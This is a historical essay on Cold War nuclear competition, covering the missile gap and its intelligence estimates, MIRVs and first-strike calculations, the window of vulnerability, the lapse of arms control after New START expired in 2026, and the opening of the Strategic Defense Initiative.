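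A simple illustrative calculation helps show when such caution is reasonable. Suppose that each launch site has the same chance, c, of appearing in a usable photograph, and that the chances are independent. The chance of missing all of n sites is (1 − c)ⁿ. If c is 0.05, as it might be for a few aircraft flights over a vast country, there is a 60 per cent chance of missing all of ten sites, so empty photographs are weak evidence. If c is 0.5, the chance is 25 per cent for two sites and only 0.1 per cent for ten. Empty photographs are therefore stronger evidence against a large force than against a small one.

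U-2 photographs showed analysts what the Soviet test ranges looked like, but not whether the Soviets were building launchers elsewhere. At the height of the missile gap controversy, Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. The flights ended after the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on 1 May 1960, while it was on its way to photograph suspected ICBM complexes at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

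CORONA was the first American reconnaissance satellite programme. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, although they were less sharp. In December a satellite photographed an ICBM site for the first time, at Plesetsk. By the summer of 1961 analysts could recognise launch complexes in the field by their resemblance to the launch areas at the test ranges, and could rule out many suspected sites.

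By early 1961 it was plausible that the Soviets had so few R-7s because they were waiting for a replacement. On 24 October 1960 a new type of ICBM had exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. Moscow announced that he had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into the area and then a three-month pause in testing. Test flights of a new missile followed early the next year.

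Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was cultivating the impression of a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed. He also supplied secret documents about how Soviet missile units worked. But an agent can be misinformed or working for the other side, and the estimate issued three weeks after his report still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. Parkinson and Potter think his testimony alone could not have ended belief in the gap.

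Satellite photographs closed the gap that September, when the National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, which is close to the second case in the illustration. They also assumed that new complexes would have eight launchers each, so a force of 200 launchers would fill 25 complexes, and about a dozen of those should have appeared in photographs. The agencies had found five that were confirmed or possible. A force of 25 launchers would need only three complexes, and there was a one-in-eight chance that the satellites had missed all three. The agencies kept 25 as their upper figure because they could not exclude a few undetected sites.

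The real chances of missing each site were not independent, however, because one wrong assumption about where the Soviets liked to build could cause analysts to miss many sites. They had not suspected two of the five complexes before satellites found them. The method also works only for things that can be photographed, which excludes most progress in software, including AI. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50 launchers.

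Satellite photographs improved the forecasts as well as the count. A launch site took at least about a year and a half to build, so most of the launchers that would be ready by mid-1963 had to be under construction, or about to be, by the end of 1961. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the later count was 91.

### Khrushchev's bluff and its exposure

In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". It was one of many such claims, which Soviet secrecy made hard to disprove. He hoped to gain political advantage from a force he did not have, especially over Berlin, where he was pressing the Western powers to accept a German peace treaty on his terms.

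Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examine the conflict between secrecy and display that Brodie described, as it arises in long peacetime rivalries. They argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate and that the rival may not be able to counter. A state can also use disclosure to make a rival waste money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that disclosure may provoke spending on countermeasures to a weapon the rival only partly understands.

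Khrushchev's position was unusual because he had little to reveal. He advertised real missile tests and hid how few missiles he had. This gave him some of the political benefit of a large force without the expense of building one, but only while the Americans could not count his missiles. It also gave them a reason to build more of their own, the danger that Schelling thought Soviet leaders had overlooked.

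By the autumn of 1961 the United States was keeping secret how much it knew about Soviet missiles. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, criticises Green and Long for treating concealment and disclosure too much as alternatives, since a government can reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it. The Kennedy administration did much the same with its intelligence, publishing the conclusion but keeping the satellite photographs secret. The conditions that Green and Long identify also fit the case quite well, since the United States could replace a lost satellite and the Soviet Union had no proven way to stop its satellites.

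The public learned of the conclusion in stages. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH that the Pentagon's new leaders had decided by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told reporters so, which embarrassed the White House. If Gilpatric remembered the date correctly, they decided before they had the evidence, because the agencies did not cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers until September. Four days after the cut, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the alarm, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs.

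Gilpatric gave the official version in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October. The State Department and Kennedy had approved the speech, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts, as quoted in *Kennedy Spokesman* on the history blog Real Time 1960s. He said that any enemy move that brought American nuclear forces into play would be "an act of self-destruction". His claim about second-strike capability mattered more than the comparison of missile numbers. He said that the force the United States would have left after a surprise attack was at least as large as the force the Soviets could use to make one.

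In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric confirmed that Berlin was one reason for the speech. The speech may have discouraged further Soviet pressure on Berlin, but it cannot have caused the first easing of tension, because Khrushchev had lifted his latest deadline for a German treaty four days earlier.

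### The American build-up

The fear of a gap affected American policy from the start. The lawyer H. Rowan Gaither led a committee studying civil defence for Eisenhower. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, it warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy American bombers on their bases. It recommended protecting and dispersing the bombers, raising the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. Eisenhower rejected most of the programme as too expensive, but the Washington Post obtained the main findings in December. *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*, a web page at the University of Oregon, links the report to the claims of a missile gap in the 1960 campaign and to the military programmes that the Democrats began after winning.

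In early 1961 Kennedy ordered more Polaris submarines and expanded the capacity to produce Minuteman, a solid-fuelled ICBM that crews could launch from an underground silo within minutes. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The missile gap helps to explain why the build-up began so fast. It explains the final size less well, because McNamara settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after the intelligence agencies had corrected their estimate. His reasons by then included pressure from Congress and from the Air Force, which wanted more.

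The new weapons also suited the needs of deterrence better than the earlier focus on numbers had. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written soon after Sputnik, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that people had misunderstood the technological race as a matter of matching the other side's striking forces. He thought keeping a force that could retaliate after an attack was much harder than most people believed. By this standard, a missile gap was dangerous mainly because American bombers stood on a limited number of unprotected bases. Submarines and silos reduced that danger however many missiles the Soviets had. But Soviet planners had a few dozen ICBMs when they saw hundreds of new American missiles, and they had reason to worry about their own ability to retaliate.

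### The disputed link to Cuba

A year after Gilpatric's speech, the United States discovered Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. Some historians link the deployment directly to the speech. Khrushchev could no longer use an imaginary ICBM force politically and could not build a real one quickly, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 the agencies had counted about 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most aimed at Europe. The same missiles could reach American cities from Cuba. Moscow planned about 40 launchers there, roughly as many as the 38 ICBM launchers it had in mid-1962.

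Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on Gilpatric's speech as a defence analyst, came to believe that it had contributed to the crisis. The archive's description of Ellsberg's *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his memoir, quotes his phrase about "greasing the skids" towards the crisis. Khrushchev already knew about his own weakness, but he learned from the speech that the Americans knew of it too and were willing to say so in public.

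The rival explanation is that Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, which he had good reason to expect after the failed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961. In his memoirs he gave this as his main purpose, although he also mentioned the balance of power. Garthoff points out in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that for many years these memoirs, which Khrushchev produced without official records, were almost the only source on the decision to deploy the missiles. Gilpatric did not think the missiles had changed the strategic balance much. In WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* he called them an important tactical step that would have complicated American policy in NATO and Berlin.

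The two motives are compatible, and the ICBM shortage was probably one of them. A few missiles would have been enough to deter an invasion, and short-range weapons might have been sufficient. A force that doubled the number of Soviet launchers able to strike the United States is easier to explain if Khrushchev also wanted to narrow the real missile gap. He might still have sent missiles to Cuba if Gilpatric had not publicized the American lead, since the lead would still have existed.

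### Do overestimates drive arms races?

Many critics of American policy came to use the missile gap as the standard example of how an arms race works. Planners who are unsure what a rival will build prepare for the worst case. The rival sees the buildup and does the same, and both end up with more weapons than either wanted. McNamara himself later drew the same general conclusion from the episode.

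*Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which secretaries of defense had presented to Congress between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviets actually deployed. The middle of the forecast range exceeded the actual number in only two cases, and the top of the range reached it in only nine. For ICBMs, the middle of the range averaged two-thirds of the number eventually deployed.

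He also argued that the missile gap was only an ICBM gap, and that during the same years American analysts underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they overestimated those aimed at the United States. The National Intelligence Estimates support at least the claim of an underestimate. In February 1960 the agencies expected about 250 medium-range launchers in mid-1961 and no increase after that, but by September 1961 they expected 350 to 450 medium- and intermediate-range launchers within two years.

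Wohlstetter further objected in *Rivals, but No "Race"* that even a real overestimate need not lead to a larger force, because a government may decide that competing is not worth the cost. McNamara, for example, rejected a large missile defence of American cities partly because he expected the Soviets to be able to overwhelm it. An underestimate can also lead to spending. In the 1950s the United States built expensive air defences against bombers after influential studies had assumed that ICBMs would not arrive before the late 1960s.

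His figures disprove the claim that American officials always overestimated, but they are weaker evidence against the view that an overestimate can speed up an arms race. The 51 forecasts are not independent tests, since most of them concern the same Soviet build-up and many repeat the previous year's mistake. They also begin in 1962, after the missile gap had already encouraged the American expansion of the early 1960s. That expansion may even be one reason why the Soviets later built more than Washington expected. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* recounts the long debate that the articles started in that journal. Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, opposed him, arguing that each superpower was copying the other.

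In Wohlstetter's data, American estimates of how many Soviet ICBM launchers already under construction would be finished by a given date were on average only 3 per cent too low. For launchers not yet started, the actual increase was three times the middle of the estimated range. Satellites let analysts count launchers but could not show what Moscow would decide to build, so these forecasts, like those of the missile gap, relied on assumptions about Soviet plans. In 1960 analysts assumed that Moscow wanted a large force soon, and a few years later many officials assumed that it would settle for a small one.

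## MIRVs: how multiple warheads reward striking first

When each missile carried one warhead, analysts who counted Soviet launchers also knew roughly how many warheads those launchers could fire. With MIRVs, a launcher count no longer revealed this, because a country could add warheads without digging new silos and satellites could not photograph what was under a missile's nose cone. MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

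### How one missile reaches several targets

A missile with MIRVs flies like any other until its main engines burn out. A small final stage called the bus, which has a guidance system and thrusters, then carries the warheads onwards. The bus turns to the correct angle, releases a warhead, changes its velocity slightly and releases the next. On a flight of 10,000 kilometres, changing the bus's speed by only 10 metres per second between two releases can land the second warhead about 60 kilometres from the first. The bus has limited fuel, so its targets must all lie within one region.

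Some earlier missiles carried several warheads without a bus. These multiple re-entry vehicles (MRVs) fell in a cluster around a single target. They could devastate a city or confuse a missile defence, but they could not attack silos many kilometres apart.

Minuteman III, the first American missile with MIRVs, entered service in 1970 with three 170-kiloton warheads. Poseidon followed on submarines in 1971 and could carry up to 14 40-kiloton warheads.

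### Why the United States built MIRVs

*The Origin of MIRV*, a case study from the 1980s that draws on Ted Greenwood's detailed study *Making the MIRV* (1975), traces the idea to 1960–1964. Planners choosing targets for the Minuteman force in 1961 and 1962 had more aim points than missiles. If each missile could carry several warheads, the same force could cover the whole list. The Pentagon decided in late 1964 to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and the Navy's next submarine missile.

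Officials also wanted to overcome Soviet missile defences, since several warheads are harder to intercept than one. Many people came to believe this was the original purpose, but Melvin Laird, President Nixon's secretary of defense, told senators in 1969 that the Pentagon had been paying for MIRV research before it knew the Soviets were building a defence system around Moscow.

Cost was the third reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted more ICBMs and a large missile defence, and McNamara opposed both. MIRVs helped him limit the number of launchers, because the Air Force could cover more targets with the missiles it had. They also strengthened his case against missile defence. The Chiefs had at first preferred a single large warhead on each missile, and civilian officials had to persuade them that several small ones were better.

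Physics supported the civilians' position, because the distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield. A 50-kiloton warhead has 1/200 the yield of a 10-megaton warhead but about a sixth of its blast radius. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that ten of the small warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields or unprotected missile sites as the single large one. Against hardened silos, the advantage was only 1.2 to 1.7 times.

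Officials gave different reasons to different audiences. In *Why MIRV?*, Krepon collects five public arguments for the programme and notes that some advocates contradicted themselves. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, told senators in March 1974 that the United States would not deploy MIRVs if the Soviets had no missile defence. By then the two countries had agreed to limit such defences severely, and the American deployment was in its fourth year.

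The physicist Herbert York, who had been the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, doubted that any official could have stopped MIRVs. Several independent projects had produced the necessary technology, including an upper stage for the Titan III rocket that could place several satellites in different orbits. York concluded in 1972 that if one route had been closed, engineers would have reached the same weapon by another. *The Origin of MIRV* disputes this, arguing that officials had explicitly asked for such a weapon and then chose to deploy it. The Soviet case supports the objection. Soviet engineers showed a related skill on their early Venus probes, when they ejected a second vehicle from an orbiting craft, but the Soviet Union fielded MIRVs only more than a decade later.

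### The arithmetic of a first strike

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on its yield, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads land. Yield and silo strength together determine the lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the probability that one warhead destroys the silo is

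1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the probability is 0.5 by definition. When it is twice the CEP, the probability is 0.94.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and LR/CEP is 1.5. One warhead then destroys a silo with probability 0.79, and two warheads fired at the same silo destroy it with probability 0.96. The table shows the expected results for an attacker that fires two warheads at each silo it attacks, first with single-warhead missiles and then with ten-warhead missiles.

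| Attacking force | Silos attacked | Silos destroyed, LR/CEP = 1.5 | Silos destroyed, LR/CEP = 0.75 | Attacker's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with one warhead each | 50 | 48 | 27 | 0 |
| 20 missiles with ten warheads each | 100 | 96 | 54 | 80 |

With single-warhead missiles, the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. It could fire one at every silo and expect to destroy 79 missiles, but it would have none left while the rival still had 21. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker fires a fifth of its force, destroys nearly all of the rival's missiles and keeps 80 of its own to threaten the rival's cities.

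The rival can make the same calculation. If both sides have ten-warhead missiles, whichever attacks first can expect to have 80 missiles left against the other's 4. A government that believes war is coming anyway therefore has a reason to attack at once, which is the opposite of crisis stability. A silo-based missile with MIRVs is also an attractive target, because the attacker can destroy ten warheads by using two. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, calls this objection the "exchange ratio thesis" and traces it to a 1962 report by scientists associated with the Institute for Defense Analyses. Potter found that supporters of MIRVs rarely challenged it.

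But the threat depends heavily on accuracy. If the warheads miss by twice as much, so that LR/CEP falls to 0.75, two warheads have only a 0.54 probability of destroying a silo. The attacker still destroys more missiles than it uses, but 46 of the rival's silos survive, with 460 warheads if each missile carries ten. To restore the earlier result, the attacker would have to aim eight warheads at each silo instead of two, which would take 80 of its 100 missiles.

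Missile failures reduce the damage further. If 15 per cent of missiles fail and both warheads for a silo come from the same missile, even the accurate force would destroy only 81 silos on average, not 96. Planners can raise the figure to 89 by taking the two warheads from different missiles, a method known as cross-targeting.

The attacker's warheads can also disable each other, an effect that planners call fratricide. The first explosion at a silo throws up debris and produces blast and radiation that may destroy the second warhead or push it off course. In the worst case, the first explosion always disables the second warhead, and cross-targeting destroys 77 silos. Planners can space out the arrivals, but the defender may then launch its surviving missiles between them. No country has tested such an attack, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

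Even in the table's best result for the attacker, about four silos survive, and the chance that none does is only about 1 per cent. Four missiles with ten warheads each could destroy many cities, so the damage from retaliation may still far exceed anything the attacker hopes to gain.

The calculation also leaves out submarines. Greater accuracy does not help against a submarine hidden at sea, and MIRVs greatly increase the number of warheads it can fire in retaliation. *The Origin of MIRV* puts the American submarine force at more than 5,000 warheads after the conversion to Poseidon. But putting so many warheads on one submarine makes it a greater loss if the enemy finds it.

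A government that fears for its silos can also plan to launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. This policy, called launch on warning, deters an attack on silos if the attacker believes the government would follow it. But an ICBM takes only about half an hour to arrive, so leaders would have minutes to decide whether the warning was real. *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People, argued that potentially dangerous computer errors were routine in the American warning system. MIRVs can thus make nuclear war more likely even if they tempt no one to attack, because they give the threatened side a reason to rely on a hasty decision.

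### Moscow's alarm and the failure to ban MIRVs

The Soviet Union had good reason to worry about its silos. At the end of the 1960s, most of its ICBMs were in silos that could withstand no more than about 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure (Podvig 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). Nitze's comparison had shown how well small warheads worked against unprotected missile sites, and these silos were little better protected. The United States could now add thousands of warheads without adding launchers, which Soviet satellites could count.

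Soviet officials argued over whether to keep their vulnerable missile force, which would be useful mainly in a first strike, or build missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. The dispute was so fierce that participants called it the "small civil war". They chose multiple-warhead missiles in stronger silos. Podvig finds that the main purpose was to have more warheads available for retaliation. In the Stimson Center's *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin put more emphasis on Moscow's desire for parity with the United States and its reaction to American interest in counterforce.

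A ban was still possible when the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, because neither side had deployed MIRVs. But each side proposed a ban that the other was bound to refuse. The Americans, who had nearly finished testing, offered to ban deployment but wanted to go on producing and storing MIRVs. The Soviets, who had not tested any, offered to ban production and deployment but wanted to be free to test them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoirs that a cynic might suspect the two sides of secretly cooperating to prevent a ban.

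American officials objected that nobody could verify a ban. The Soviets had tested a heavy missile, the SS-9, with three MRVs, and Pentagon officials said they could not rule out that the warheads were MIRVs. But no country could rely on an untested bus, and the United States could observe flight tests from a distance. An official advisory committee under John McCloy told the Nixon administration that the United States could monitor a ban on further tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. Krepon's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) concludes that both governments cared more about their freedom of action than about verification.

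The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers but left MIRVs unrestricted. This made MIRVs more valuable, because adding warheads was now the simplest legal way to enlarge a missile force. William Hyland, an aide to Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of the talks. He thought it had harmed American security but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have imposed a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to accept it.

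The Soviet Union deployed its first missiles with MIRVs in 1974. That October, White House staff warned in a briefing paper on proposals for the next agreement, the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting, 10/18/1974* (1974), that limiting only the number of weapons could lead to a "massive technological arms race" in other features, such as MIRVs. A month later, in Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. Kissinger told reporters afterwards that he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk.

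Krepon doubts that this regret was candid. He argues that Kissinger and the other participants knew in advance that MIRVs would bring many more warheads, make land-based missiles more vulnerable and speed up the arms race. The record supports Krepon on the main point, because critics had made the exchange-ratio argument since 1962 and senators debated it at length in 1969. Kissinger could more plausibly have said that he understood the risks and accepted them.

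The United States had serious reasons to accept MIRVs. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was hostile to military spending. Laird argued in 1985 that MIRVs had been the only feasible response because they were fairly cheap and ensured that more warheads would survive a first strike. Brendan Green and Austin Long, in their chapter of the Stimson Center volume, add that American leaders believed allies and rivals judged a country's strength partly by the nuclear balance, even when the differences had little military meaning. These leaders also feared that restraint would encourage Soviet pressure on NATO.

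These arguments justify MIRVs on submarines better than MIRVs in silos. Poseidon multiplied the warheads that would survive a Soviet attack without offering the Soviets an easy target. Minuteman III also added to the warheads that might survive, but it made each silo a more valuable target. The Soviet Union, with its larger missiles, could also copy the weapon on a larger scale. Senator Henry Jackson warned of this in 1972, saying that the Soviets had 50 per cent more launchers and 400 per cent more throw weight, the total weight their missiles could carry. Jackson concluded that the United States had to keep its own MIRVs, but his figures were also a reason to seek a ban.

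### The window of vulnerability

By the mid-1970s the United States had about 2,200 ICBM warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year. American critics of the SALT process began to argue that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most of the Minuteman force. In one common version of this argument, as few as 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 per cent of the American ones. As in the second row of the table, 210 missiles with ten warheads each could aim two warheads at nearly all of the 1,054 American silos.

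The critics feared that such an attack, even if it did not disarm the United States completely, would leave the president without weapons accurate enough to strike the remaining Soviet silos. He could still attack Soviet cities with submarines and bombers, but the Soviets would then destroy American cities with their reserve missiles, so he might not retaliate at all. If both governments foresaw this, the Soviets could apply pressure in a crisis without firing anything. This period of danger, which became known as the "window of vulnerability", would last from the early 1980s, when the Soviets would have enough accurate missiles, until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s.

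Intelligence estimates seemed to support the argument. In 1976 the CIA invited a panel of outside experts, Team B, to examine the same evidence as its own analysts. The panel concluded that the Soviets were seeking the ability to win a nuclear war, and it challenged the official estimate of their missiles' accuracy. In October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of their missiles, several years earlier than the agencies had expected. American analysts estimated the CEP of these missiles at 220 to 280 metres. In the National Intelligence Estimate for 1981, the agencies concluded that two Soviet warheads had a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and that this would rise to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

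Podvig compared these estimates with Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War, which showed that the improved missiles had a CEP of 350 to 400 metres. If the ratio is 1.5 at the middle of the American range, it falls to 1.0 at the middle of the Soviet range, and two perfectly reliable warheads destroy 75 silos in 100 instead of 96. When Podvig applied the Soviet figures to the missiles deployed, he found that by 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. Missiles with a CEP of 220 metres entered service only in 1988.

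Most of this evidence comes from the papers of one official, Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's leadership on the defence industry. But the papers include technical records that he had little reason to falsify, such as flight test results. Those tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, less than the distance to the American silos, so the missiles may have been even less accurate in war. Podvig's calculation assumes that 85 per cent of missiles work and ignores fratricide. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, it gives the same results as the intelligence estimates, so the disagreement comes from the data, not the method.

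American analysts made the opposite mistake about Soviet silos. Some estimated that the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest could withstand about 1,500, and about 40 per cent of the silos in 1979 could withstand 150 or less. In 1978 the agencies thought that about 650 Soviet silo-based missiles would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 would have survived in 1979, and fewer in the following years as American missiles improved. By these figures the Soviet Union had more reason than the United States to fear for its silos, especially since it depended on them more.

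The documents also suggest that Soviet planners were mainly concerned with retaliation. The Soviet Union spent heavily on missiles that could be fired after nuclear explosions nearby, on mobile missiles and on early-warning radars. Some missiles could be launched within three minutes of an attack on their silos. In 1980 the Soviets shelved a guided warhead that would have made a first strike much more effective, but resumed work on it four years later. They planned for about 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads in the 1980s, while American analysts projected as many as 10,000 by 1988.

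Analysts in Washington could not see any of this at the time. They had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force for a decade, so they had some reason to expect the worst, and accuracy is harder to observe than the number of silos. But the central claim was weak even if the American estimates were right. In their December 1980 estimate, the agencies judged that the other American forces could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's economic value. To strike first, Soviet leaders would have had to stake their country on the belief that a president who had just lost many of his citizens would not use those forces.

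Kissinger nevertheless accepted the idea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) reported that his view implied five to seven dangerous years. But the magazine also pointed out that the theory was exclusively Western and that nobody could cite a Soviet authority who supported it. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

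The United States had meanwhile developed the MX, a missile with ten accurate warheads, partly in response to the supposed window. Successive governments could not agree on a way to base it that would be hard for the Soviets to attack. The commission recommended placing the MX in existing Minuteman silos, and the first entered service in 1986. The MX threatened Soviet silos far more than Minuteman III did. But because it sat in a fixed silo, the Soviets could destroy ten American warheads by using two of their own.

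### MIRVs since the Cold War

Arms control limited MIRVs before it reduced them. SALT II, signed in 1979, barred both sides from increasing the number of warheads on their existing types of missile. Podvig notes that the Soviets had considered a version of one missile with 38 warheads, although they may have dropped it because it was impractical. START I, the first treaty to cut strategic weapons substantially, followed in 1991. Its preamble calls strategic stability a common interest, but *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each side used its own idea of stability to advance its agenda.

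START II came closest to the remedy implied by the exchange calculation. The treaty, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles while allowing them on submarines. These terms also suited the United States, which kept more of its warheads at sea. START II never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences.

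The United States later took the same step on its own. In 2010 the Pentagon decided to keep only one warhead on each Minuteman III, though some still carried up to three and many already had just one. The Pentagon said this would reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). Russia kept MIRVs on many of its land-based missiles.

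New START, which came into force in 2011, allowed MIRVs. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each decide how to distribute the warheads among them. It also provided for inspections and for notices of weapon movements. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 of these notices, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). The inspections mattered especially for MIRVs because an inspector at a missile base can count the warheads on a missile, which a satellite cannot do. Both measures largely stopped in 2023, when Russia ended inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

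New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had supported an extension the previous September, but President Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). His administration wanted China to take part. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein discussed reports of an informal promise to do nothing drastic for six months (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The White House spokeswoman had said she knew of no agreement to keep the limits (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026).

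Six months later the two governments were not even discussing the matter, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had accused Washington in July of being ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", in an interview with the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). He probably meant its ability to put stored warheads back on missiles that now carry fewer than they could.

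Returning warheads to existing missiles is the quickest way for either country to enlarge its force, because it requires no new silos or submarines. On 3 March 2026 the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III with two re-entry vehicles. The Air Force said it had scheduled the launch years in advance and was not responding to current events, according to Military Times' *Air Force test launches Minuteman III with multiple reentry vehicles* (2026). The test is therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, but it showed that the option remains. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* suggests that the end of New START may lead the United States to reconsider MIRVs for its ICBMs. Without inspections, neither country's analysts could easily tell whether the other had added warheads.

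China was slow to adopt MIRVs, first putting them on the DF-5B, a large silo-based missile, by 2015. In the Stimson Center's volume, published the following year, Jeffrey Lewis argued that Beijing mainly wanted to demonstrate technical skill and showed little interest in counterforce. He added that this could change if relations with the United States deteriorated. The force has since grown much faster. Tandon cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023, and the Pentagon expects 1,000 by 2030. A larger stockpile allows China to use more MIRVs, but it does not prove that China intends to attack silos, since a country that fears for its second-strike capability would also build more warheads.

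The Stimson Center's contributors expected India to follow China, and Pakistan to follow India. Pakistan announced the first test of its multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, in January 2017. India tested MIRVs on its long-range Agni-V in March 2024. Both have far fewer warheads than the superpowers had in the 1970s, so neither could repeat the attack in the table. But a few accurate warheads are enough to threaten a small arsenal kept at a few sites, and the short distance between the two countries leaves much less time for warning.

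No treaty or negotiation covers any of these programmes. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They did not announce arms-control talks, which China has consistently refused to join because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

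## The Strategic Defense Initiative: answering a defence that did not exist

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only small defences against long-range missiles, and missiles with MIRVs could have overwhelmed much larger ones. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan nevertheless called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, never produced a working defence of the country. But the Soviet Union had to decide how to respond before it knew whether the American technology would work, because new missiles take many years to develop.

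### What Reagan proposed

Reagan set a goal without describing a weapon. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas recalls that a group of experts, the Fletcher study, spent the summer of 1983 drawing up a five-year, $25 billion research plan. The government would decide whether to deploy anything only after that research. Yonas led the study's panel on directed-energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam of light or particles, and became SDI's first chief scientist.

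The planners hoped to attack missiles at several points in their flight. In the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the burning engines make a missile easy to see and it still carries all its warheads, but the defender must have weapons within reach almost at once. In midcourse the warheads coast through space for much longer, possibly among decoys. In the last minute or so they fall through the atmosphere, which slows light decoys but leaves the defender little time. If three layers of defence each stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached them, fewer than 1 per cent would get through, but in an attack with 10,000 warheads that would still be 80.

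Intercepting missiles in the boost phase required the newest technology. The Fletcher study considered chemical lasers in orbit, neutral particle beams and large ground-based lasers, and found that all of them needed many advances in science and engineering. The most disputed idea was the X-ray laser, which would channel the energy of a nuclear explosion into beams. The physicist Edward Teller promoted it, but Reagan's own science adviser, Jay Keyworth, later called it "a pack of lies".

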